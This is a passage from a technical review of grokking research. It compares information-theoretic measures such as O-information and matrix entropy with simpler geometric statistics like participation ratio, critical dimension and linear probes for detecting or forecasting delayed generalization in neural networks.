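Clauw and colleagues documented a shift between synergy and redundancy, which Riedl and Rosas cite as partial support for the conjecture. At a weight decay of 0.1, where the delay before generalization was longest, the five phases compare with the conjecture as follows.

| Phase | Observed change | Fit with the conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | high redundancy, low synergy | good |
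| Emergence | redundancy falls, synergy rises | right direction, but before the jump |
| Divergence | both fall | none |
| Delayed emergence | both rise | only for synergy |
| Decoupling | synergy falls, redundancy rises, test accuracy rises | opposite direction |

The fit is better at a weight decay of 2, where the shift to synergy leads directly into the decoupling phase. Comparing the start of training with the moment just before the jump would then seem to confirm the conjecture, but comparing the start and end of the jump would suggest the reverse. With large initial weights and no weight decay, redundancy dropped well before synergy rose, so the two changes need not happen at the same time.

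A weaker version of the conjecture would fit most of these observations. Synergy might rise while the network is finding a general solution, and redundancy might return as the network consolidates it. But this version is based on the same curves it explains, so it needs to be tested in new experiments. It also no longer predicts that synergy dominates during the jump itself.

### Hidden neurons and outputs

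Ω can have opposite signs for the hidden neurons and the outputs of the same network. Suppose three hidden neurons encode two independent bits and their XOR, while three outputs each depend only on the XOR. Ω is −1 bit for the neurons and +1 bit for the outputs.

An ideal solution to modular addition can also have redundant outputs. In the rotation algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found, the score for a candidate answer depends only on its distance from the correct sum, in either direction around the circle. For p = 97, one score usually leaves two possible sums and so provides 5.61 of the 6.60 bits, assuming that different distances give different scores. Any two scores together determine the sum. For three scores, the formula for Ω gives

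$$\Omega = 6.60 + 3\times(5.61-6.60) \approx +3.63 \text{ bits}.$$

The inputs and their sum have an Ω of −6.60 bits, so a network can solve a maximally synergistic task perfectly and still have redundant outputs. The Bari group's result is therefore compatible with synergy in hidden layers, but it can't confirm or refute a claim about them, and a tensor network has no hidden neurons to check.

### The most extreme groups and the whole layer

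Clauw and colleagues searched for the groups with the lowest and highest Ω, while Riedl and Rosas propose testing the representation as a whole. The two approaches can give different results for the same change. For example, in a layer of eight neurons where five are copies of one bit and three are independent bits, Ω is +3 for the whole layer, and the lowest value for any group is 0. If one of the three independent neurons then becomes the XOR of the other two, the lowest value drops to −1, but Ω for the whole layer stays positive, at +2.

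A search would detect new synergy here, but a test for a change in the overall sign would not. This could well happen in real layers, since they may contain many similar neurons.

### With and without the correct answer

Including the correct answer in the measure could reverse the direction again. A layer that only passes on a and b has 6.60 bits of synergy about their sum and no redundancy. Once a later layer has computed the sum and represents it in several neurons, the same 6.60 bits are redundant. This change from synergy to redundancy would fit the final phase in the hidden-neuron study, but Clauw and colleagues left the answer out of their measure, so their curves can't show whether it happened.

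Riedl and Rosas define emergence as synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes, but the Ω in their proposed test does not include an outcome. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a measure closer to their definition. It quantifies the information available only when a network processes all input features together, and it weights the data so that the synergy relates to correct predictions instead of arbitrary outputs. With such a measure, complicated dependence among neurons would not by itself count as progress.

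### A synergistic core in language models

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from much larger networks. The team, which also includes Rosas, ranked attention heads by their pairwise synergy and redundancy. They recorded the size of each head's output while a model generated 100 tokens (words or word fragments) in response to prompts from six categories, ranging from grammar correction to abstract reasoning.

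For every pair of heads, they measured how much information the two sizes at one token carry about the two sizes at the next. They counted information as synergy only if it was synergistic at both tokens, and as redundancy only if it was redundant at both. A head's final score is the difference between its synergy rank and its redundancy rank.

Synergy dominated in the middle layers, and redundancy dominated in the early and late ones. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the team measured experts (sub-networks that the model activates selectively) instead of attention heads. In saved checkpoints of Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the earliest steps and emerged gradually during training.

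They then intervened on the heads:

| Intervention | Heads affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switching heads off one after another | most synergistic first, or random order | synergistic heads changed the predicted next tokens more |
| Adding noise to the weights | top 25% by synergy, redundant heads, or random heads | synergistic heads lowered accuracy on the MATH benchmark most, redundant heads least |
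| Supervised fine-tuning | 50% most synergistic, 50% most redundant, or a random 50% | no significant difference |
| Reinforcement learning | same three groups | training synergistic heads gave the highest MATH accuracy |

The two fine-tuning experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs per group. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example solutions, while reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts. With reinforcement learning, synergistic heads had an advantage over random heads (Hedges' g of about 1.4) and over redundant heads (5.0). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, so a large value can reflect a modest gain in accuracy if the runs vary little.

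Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that synergy matters for generalization because earlier research linked reinforcement learning to generalization and supervised fine-tuning to memorization. This contrast parallels grokking, but the experiment didn't separate synergy from position in the network. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so the effects of training or damaging them could come from their position. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layers would help separate the two explanations.

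The study also provides only indirect evidence on the conjecture. The ranks compare heads at the same checkpoint, so the pattern in Pythia-1B shows that synergy became concentrated in the middle layers, but not that the whole model moved from redundancy to synergy. Even if the whole model did, the gradual change would fit poorly with an abrupt switch, and the team did not compare the change with a jump in generalization.

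The study measures only pairs of heads, so it would also miss a parity of three bits, the kind of dependence that motivates the conjecture. It measures each pair's synergy about the same two heads' future activity, so a pair could have strong synergy without contributing to a correct answer.

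## What the measures add to simpler geometric statistics

Researchers can track a network through training without information theory by adding up its squared weights, counting its inactive neurons, or measuring how many dimensions its representations occupy and how well they separate the classes. An information measure is worth its extra difficulty only if it shows something these statistics miss. Matrix entropy adds little to them because it is a measure of effective dimension. O-information can show something new, although the version that Clauw and colleagues computed for hidden neurons depends only on pairwise correlations.

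### The simpler statistics

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. It takes the least compute of these statistics, but it can change when the network's behaviour does not. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network computes the same function with a different norm. The norm also doesn't always fall during grokking. *Two Speeds of Learning* cites an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which a network without weight decay grokked modular addition while its weight norm rose.

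The entries of a similarity matrix are cosine similarities. Researchers often also compute these similarities for embeddings, the learned vectors that represent the input numbers. The share of inactive neurons is the percentage of ReLU neurons that output 0.

Other statistics estimate how many dimensions a set of vectors occupies. Counting the nonzero eigenvalues of their similarity matrix rarely helps, since real data produce many tiny ones. The participation ratio gives large eigenvalues more influence:

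$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio (PR) is k. Effective rank is also k in this case, but it is usually defined as the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the normalized eigenvalues or singular values.

Unlike all of these, measures of class separability use the correct answers, for example by comparing the spread within classes with the distance between classes, or by training a new linear classifier on the representations.

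### Matrix entropy as an effective dimension

The definition of effective rank already contains matrix entropy. Raising 2 to the power of a layer's matrix entropy in bits gives the effective rank of its similarity matrix. At order 2, the version that Tan and Huang use in their proofs, the connection is to the participation ratio. They write this entropy as 2 log n minus the logarithm of the sum of the squared entries of K. The eigenvalues of K add up to n, and their squares add up to that same sum, so

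$$H_2(K)=\log\frac{n^2}{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}=\log \mathrm{PR}(K).$$

The participation ratio also equals 1 divided by the average squared cosine similarity between samples, counting each sample's similarity with itself, so it can be computed without eigenvalues. For two samples with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the average is 0.82 and the participation ratio is 1.22.

Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the entropy and the corresponding dimension rise and fall at the same checkpoints, so plotting both adds no information about timing. The choice of order can matter much more. If one normalized eigenvalue is 0.5 and fifty others are 0.01 each, the participation ratio is 3.9 but the effective rank is 14.1, because the effective rank uses order 1, which gives the many small eigenvalues more weight.

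Matrix mutual information at order 2 also has a geometric form. If s₁ and s₂ are the similarities of the same pair of samples in two layers, and angle brackets denote the average over all pairs, then

$$I_2(K_1;K_2)=\log\frac{\langle s_1^2s_2^2\rangle}{\langle s_1^2\rangle\langle s_2^2\rangle}.$$

The mutual information is positive when pairs that are similar in one layer tend to be similar in the other. If the second matrix comes from class labels, its entries are 1 for two samples of the same class and 0 otherwise. The formula then becomes the logarithm of the ratio of the average squared similarity within classes to the average over all pairs, which measures class separability. For example, with ten equally common classes and an average squared similarity of 0.5 within classes and 0.1 between them, the overall average is 0.14 and the mutual information is log₂(0.5/0.14), or about 1.84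 bits.

In these cases, the information measure differs from the simpler statistic only in its name, its logarithm and its fixed upper limit of log n. The limit is useful for comparing layers of different widths, but the measure still describes angles between samples, not what the layer has learned. Tan and Huang compared their measures with the weight norm, but not with the participation ratio of the same outputs. Their result therefore supports the claim that the geometry of the outputs changes at the generalization jump, but it doesn't show that an information measure is needed to detect the change.

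### Equal dimensions, different O-information

O-information is different because groups of neurons with the same effective dimension can have positive, negative or zero O-information. The table shows three groups of three neurons, described by the correlations between them. The eigenvalues come from the correlation matrix between neurons instead of the similarity matrix between samples, and Ω is the O-information calculated for Gaussian variables.

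| Correlations between the three pairs | Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Ω (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.85, 1, 0.15 | 2.03 | −0.27 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.49 | 1.98, 0.51, 0.51 | 2.03 | +0.12 |
| 0, 0, √0.72 (about 0.849) | 1.85, 1, 0.15 | 2.03 | 0 |

The participation ratio depends only on the sum of the squared correlations, which is about 0.72 in each group. The ratio is therefore about the same for all three groups, even though the first is synergistic, the second is redundant, and the third consists of a related pair and a neuron unrelated to both.

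The first and third groups have the same eigenvalues, so no effective dimension of any order can distinguish them. Ω does distinguish them because it also depends on how strongly the remaining neurons are related when one is left out, and therefore on which neurons are related to which. This sensitivity could matter for grokking if, before the jump, the network changed how its dimensions were spread across neurons without changing their number.

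The Gaussian version, however, uses only the correlations between neurons. For three weakly correlated neurons, Ω is roughly 1.44 times the product of the three correlations, unless that product is close to zero. An analyst could track the average product instead and describe the result without information theory.

Exact O-information (Ω) would add more, because it distinguishes a, b and (a + b) mod 97 from three independent numbers, whereas the participation ratio is 3 for both groups. The Gaussian-copula estimator does not detect this difference, so the strongest theoretical reason to prefer O-information to geometric statistics does not apply to the published curves for hidden neurons.

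### Embedding patterns and inactive neurons

The geometric statistics also have weaknesses as predictors. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, tested several on addition modulo 53. Their network looks up an embedding for each of the two numbers, joins the embeddings, and passes them through a hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons. They trained it on half of all pairs with a weight decay of 1.

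A 53 × 53 heat map of the cosine similarity between every pair of embeddings looked random at the start of training. Faint diagonal lines appeared at epoch 300, when training accuracy reached its maximum. By epoch 450 the lines had become clearer bands, and test accuracy was beginning to rise. At epoch 1,200, with test accuracy at its maximum, the pattern was regular.

The rotation algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found explains the bands. If the embedding of x consists of cos(wx) and sin(wx), the similarity between x and y is cos(w(x − y)). This depends only on x − y, so it is constant along each diagonal.

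Salah and Yevick say that the patterns are visible long before grokking and can predict it, but the faint lines preceded the rise in test accuracy by only about 150 epochs, and the clear bands coincided with it. They judged the pattern by eye and gave no threshold. The bands also appear only if the numbers are in the right order. For multiplication, an analyst would have to sort them by exponent, which requires knowing the task. The participation ratio of the embeddings doesn't depend on the order, but it can't show what the structure is.

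An intervention gives stronger evidence that the embeddings are connected to grokking. When Salah and Yevick froze the embeddings at their random starting values, no bands formed and grokking did not occur. So in this network, learning the embeddings seems to be part of finding the general solution. This doesn't show that the bands predict grokking early, because a necessary change can happen at the same time as the jump.

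The evidence on inactive neurons is inconsistent. According to the results section, their share falls rapidly during memorization and then rises as weight decay shrinks the weights and the network needs fewer neurons. According to the abstract and conclusion, the share falls during generalization. Salah and Yevick found that stronger weight decay made the share reach its minimum earlier and shortened the grokking delay. The timing of the minimum could therefore help predict grokking, but weight decay may simply speed up both changes, as it may for synergy.

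Their dropout experiment relates more closely to redundancy. At several checkpoints, they switched off random hidden neurons and measured test accuracy. At about epoch 1,000, even a little dropout lowered test accuracy, but by about epoch 1,500 it hardly changed until they switched off more than 20% of the neurons. A network that tolerates losing neurons probably carries the same information in several of them, so this result fits the rise in redundancy that Clauw and colleagues found during the jump. Unlike O-information among neurons, the dropout test measures redundancy that affects the network's answers, but it requires labelled test data.

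They also repeated the test 100 times at a dropout rate of 0.3 and found that the variance of test accuracy peaked during the jump. Part of this peak is unavoidable, because accuracy can't vary much when its average is close to 0 or 100%.

### Separating the classes

In *Two Speeds of Learning* (May 2026), Chi-Ning Chou, Oscar Uzdelewicz and colleagues divide a network into an encoder, which turns inputs into representations, and a readout, the last linear layer, which turns representations into scores. They measure the two parts separately. Their main statistic for the encoder is the critical dimension. Suppose we project the representations of two classes onto m randomly chosen dimensions, and p(m) is the probability that a straight boundary can still separate them. In a layer with N neurons, the critical dimension is

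$$N_{\mathrm{crit}}=\sum_{m=1}^{N}\big(1-p(m)\big),$$

which is roughly the number of dimensions at which half of the projections keep the classes apart. A small value means that the classes are easy to separate from almost any angle.

The critical dimension can change even when the best possible boundary between two groups of points works just as well as before. If two round clouds of points sit side by side, the best boundary is a vertical line between them. Stretching both clouds vertically doesn't affect that boundary, but it makes a random projection more likely to mix the clouds, so the critical dimension rises.

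Using three random seeds, the team trained a fully connected network and a transformer on each of three tasks: addition modulo 113, composition of permutations of five objects, and the parity of three bits out of 40. The critical dimension fell gradually. Depending on the task and network, roughly 20–80% of its total fall for training samples, and 5–50% for test samples, came before test accuracy began to rise. This conflicts with a strict version of one theory of grokking, which implies that the encoder learns nothing useful until test accuracy jumps, so the critical dimension should stay flat and then drop.

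The test figures are more relevant to generalization, and at 5% there is little hidden progress to detect. Both ranges also include the period before the network had fitted its training data, so the fall during the plateau was smaller. On sparse parity, only one of the three transformers showed clear grokking, but the averages include all three. The result is still good evidence that the encoder changes before the jump, but it is less useful for forecasting than the word "gradual" suggests.

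Chou and colleagues also used kernel alignment to compare the similarity matrix of the representations with that of the labels. Kernel alignment is closely related to matrix mutual information at order 2, but it multiplies centered similarities instead of squared ones. Before the jump, the alignment was much higher on training samples than on test samples. The gap peaked around the time training accuracy levelled off, and it disappeared as the network grokked. They infer that updates to the readout favoured the training samples until the encoder caught up.

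The gap was much smaller in networks that learned without a delay. These networks had different settings, and most had more training data. They also generalized, so they can't show whether the gap distinguishes a network that will grok from one that will only memorize.

The geometry can also reveal differences between architectures that accuracy does not. In both the fully connected networks and the transformers, each class's cloud of points became smaller and lower-dimensional. The centres of the clouds became more aligned with one another in the fully connected networks but less aligned in the transformers. The directions in which the clouds spread also changed in opposite ways in the two architectures, but the paper is inconsistent about whether clouds that spread in more parallel directions are easier or harder to separate.

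### The delay on MNIST

The division into encoder and readout is most useful for the MNIST example from *Omnigrok*, which was also used by Tan and Huang and by Sakamoto and Sato. Chou and colleagues trained on 1,000 images with initial weights six times their usual size. At intervals they froze the encoder and trained a new linear readout, called a linear probe, on the same images with strong weight decay.

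Before the jump, the difference between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for the probe, so the network's own readout was using the representations poorly. At the same time, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, which means training was making the representations worse. With ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images, the delay and both warning signs disappeared. Chou and colleagues conclude that the delayed generalization comes from a poorly adjusted readout combined with deteriorating representations.

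The probe results support this well. The control experiment changes both the initial weights and the amount of data, so it can't show which is responsible. The team also points out that the network ended at about 80% test accuracy, while a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) easily reaches nearly 98%. This comparison is probably unfair, since that accuracy is typical of training on all 60,000 images.

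If the diagnosis is right, a result from this MNIST set-up is weaker evidence about grokking in general, because a measure that changes when test accuracy jumps may only reflect the network's recovery from a bad start. Test accuracy can also rise through changes to the readout alone. Statistics computed only from hidden representations, including O-information among hidden neurons, cannot detect this because the hidden activations stay the same. Clauw and colleagues took the large initial weights from this set-up for one of their runs, but they trained on modular addition, and Chou and colleagues did not test the recipe on that task.

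### Causal scores and simpler weights

A recent study of the internal simplification of networks combines a causal measure with several entropies. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, trained 48-layer transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 97. To find out which attention heads matter, they copy a head's output from one problem into another and record how the scores for the two answers change. If y₁ is the correct answer to the original problem, y₂ the answer to the other, and ℓ the network's score, a head's causal mediation score is

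$$\big[\ell_{\text{copied}}(y_2)-\ell_{\text{copied}}(y_1)\big]-\big[\ell_{\text{original}}(y_2)-\ell_{\text{original}}(y_1)\big].$$

Suppose the original problem is 10 + 20 and the other is 50 + 7. If the score for 57 is 8 points below the score for 30 before the copy and 2 points below it after, the head's causal score is 6.

This measure is a difference in output scores, computed for one head at a time. It involves no entropy or joint distribution, so it is not an information measure, but unlike O-information it shows whether a component changes the answer. Early in training, heads with high scores were scattered across all 48 layers. After grokking, they were concentrated in the first 16 and last 16, and bypassing the heads in the middle layers hardly affected accuracy.

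Zhang and colleagues applied Shannon's formula to weights. They reduced each weight to one of four levels, cut the weight matrices into 4 × 4 blocks, and computed the entropy of how often each block occurred. This block entropy dropped at the jump, as did an estimate of algorithmic complexity (roughly, the length of the shortest program that could produce the weights), the entropy of the singular values, and the effective rank. The last two probably count as one piece of evidence, since effective rank is normally the exponential of the singular values' entropy.

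Their controls are better than those in most of the information studies. A network trained on random labels, which it could only memorize, did not show the drop in complexity. Shuffling the weights of a network that had generalized returned the complexity to nearly its initial level, so the drop came from the arrangement of the weights and not just from their sizes. However, random labels are a very different task. The drop also coincided with the jump, so the measures detect generalization here but don't forecast it.

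### Comparisons on the same training runs

*Two Speeds of Learning* doesn't compute O-information on its runs, and neither do the studies by Salah and Yevick and by Zhang and colleagues. So they can't show whether synergy rises before the critical dimension falls, or whether it adds information beyond the participation ratio.

The tensor-network study from Bari comes closest. Its entanglement entropy is the logarithm of an effective number of patterns in the weights, so it is also a geometric statistic. On Fashion-MNIST, Ω changed sign as the entropy dropped, so Ω gave no clear extra warning. The sign of Ω did distinguish the two runs, which the drop in entropy could not, but this may be because the class of bags went unrecognized. In Sakamoto and Sato's MNIST runs, mutual information gave no earlier signal than the within-class variance at two weight decay settings, and the variance is much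 easier to calculate.

Chou and colleagues ran the kind of comparison that O-information needs, although not on grokking. They repeated an earlier experiment with two-layer networks at five settings that control how much the hidden layer learns. Critical dimension ranked all five correctly throughout training, while test accuracy, the size of the weight changes and two kinds of alignment with the labels did not. A similar test could compute Ω, the participation ratio and the average squared correlation from the same ten clusters, using saved checkpoints from Clauw and colleagues' set-up. Adding Ω to the other two measures would have to improve predictions of when, or whether, a network groks.

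### Cost, labels and interpretation

The measures also differ in what they require and in what a change in them means.

| Measure | Correct answers needed? | Main calculation | A change shows that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | no | sum of squared weights | the weights have grown or shrunk |
| Share of inactive neurons | no | count of zeros | the network uses more or fewer neurons |
| Similarity of embeddings | no, but the inputs need a suitable order | inner products | a pattern among the inputs has formed |
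| Participation ratio, matrix entropy | no | squared similarities or eigenvalues | the representations occupy more or fewer dimensions |
| Critical dimension | yes | many small optimization problems | the classes have become easier or harder to separate |
| Linear probe | yes | training a new readout | the representations support better or worse answers |
| Gaussian O-information | no | determinants of correlation matrices | the balance of redundancy and synergy has shifted |

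O-information takes less computation than critical dimension. With ten clusters, the search needs only 1,023 determinants per checkpoint, of matrices no larger than 10 × 10, because removing one variable from a group leaves another group in the same search. Critical dimension took Chou and colleagues about a minute per checkpoint, or roughly three CPU-hours for a run with 200 checkpoints. Training their smallest models took one to five minutes on a GPU.

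The training set includes the correct answers, so the need for them is a limited drawback. Chou and colleagues report that their geometric measures usually rise and fall together on training and test samples, while the two accuracy curves often don't. This would let someone monitor training without a test set. However, they smoothed the curves before comparing them, and early progress differed between the two sets, which shows that curves moving in the same direction need not have the same timing.

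O-information is harder to interpret. Chou and colleagues accept that it can detect grokking but fairly object that it isn't part of a theory of why generalization is delayed. Critical dimension has a theoretical link to accuracy, at least in a simplified two-layer network, and a fall in it has a clear meaning for classification. A participation ratio of 10 can be checked against the rotation algorithm, which would produce exactly that number with five equally strong frequencies of two directions each. No one has made a comparable prediction for Ω. But critical dimension doesn't explain the timing either. It falls gradually while test accuracy jumps, and Chou and colleagues don't use it to derive when the jump should occur.
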